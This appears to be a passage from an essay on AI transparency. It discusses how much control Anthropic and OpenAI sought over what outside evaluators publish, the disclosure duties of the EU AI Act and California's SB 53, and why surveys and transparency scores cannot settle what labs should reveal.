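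### Who decides what evaluators publish

Outside evaluators can check a company's account of its own risks, but they usually depend on the company for access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them. OpenAI said much the same a few days later.

In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report, which relied on two people who knew about the negotiations. They said the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of them added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

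The companies feared that evaluators would expose trade secrets, especially evaluators who worked inside a laboratory and might later take what they had learned to a rival. This fear is reasonable, since staff changing employers is one of the main ways ideas spread. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and forbidding anyone to work at two laboratories at once. The ban on working at two laboratories would deal with that danger without giving the company any say over a report's conclusions.

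Both companies disputed part of the story. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Firms new to its models must at first let Anthropic review and approve their reports. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it normally cuts confidential details and that evaluators are free to mention any large cuts.

Under OpenAI's arrangement, readers are at least told that something is missing. Readers of METR's heavily cut October report on Anthropic were told this too, though they had to take METR's word for what the missing material showed. A right to approve the whole report is more worrying, because a company could use it to block an unfavourable report without readers ever knowing.

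### What the law requires

The companies gathered and disputed the Index's evidence between May and September 2025, so the Index mostly records what they disclosed voluntarily. Two laws now require some disclosure.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested a model, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers must also tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do, and publish a summary of its training content.

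The Act excuses open models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's weights and information about its design and use. A licence that requires large businesses to negotiate separate terms, like Meta's for Muse Spark Open, probably would not qualify. Developers of open models must still publish the summary of training content.

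The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Whether or not they release the weights, developers of these models must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, focuses on catastrophic risks. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It makes no exception for open models.

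| Who receives the information | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the training content | The developer's plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model |
| Companies building on the model | Documentation of its abilities and limits | The same public report |
| Officials | Technical documentation on request, and reports of serious incidents for models with systemic risk | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use |

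The last duty in the table addresses part of Kokotajlo's worry, since a company must send California summaries of the dangers from systems it uses only internally. But the public does not see these summaries. A developer may also black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published from the documents it does release, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

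Neither law makes a developer publish its source code or weights. The European Commission can ask for access to source code when it evaluates a model, but officials must keep it confidential. Both laws therefore separate the two kinds of openness much as Bostrom did, requiring companies to disclose risks, partly to the public and partly to officials, but letting them keep the means of building the system secret. Both laws are also public, so anyone can see what they require of companies, whereas the White House has withheld the federal government's testing framework.

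### Why popularity and transparency scores cannot settle the dispute

Most researchers surveyed in 2019 thought everyone should share a detailed account of their methods. By 2025, only five of the thirteen companies in the Index described their model's design in detail. The researchers and the companies are different groups, but the comparison suggests that what researchers consider proper has little influence on what companies do.

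Survey respondents can only guess at a norm's consequences, which determine whether it is wise. A poll of physicists in early 1939 might well have favoured publishing everything about fission, as Fermi and Joliot did, but it would not have shown whether publishing a measurement of carbon could help Germany build a reactor.

Audits have a similar problem, because they count disclosures without weighing what each one lets people do. The Index awards one point for releasing a model's weights and one for releasing the code. A laboratory that kept a dangerous self-improving system private would get neither point, the same as a laboratory hiding an ordinary model from competitors. Wan's team acknowledges the problem and lists the question of when transparency really conflicts with other values as open.

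Ioannidis's count does not show why a company has not published, either. A company with no papers may be hiding that its product does not work, as Theranos did, or it may have found something it thinks nobody should copy. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Xu that AI research could speed the development of models with serious social and safety problems whether companies publish it or keep it secret.
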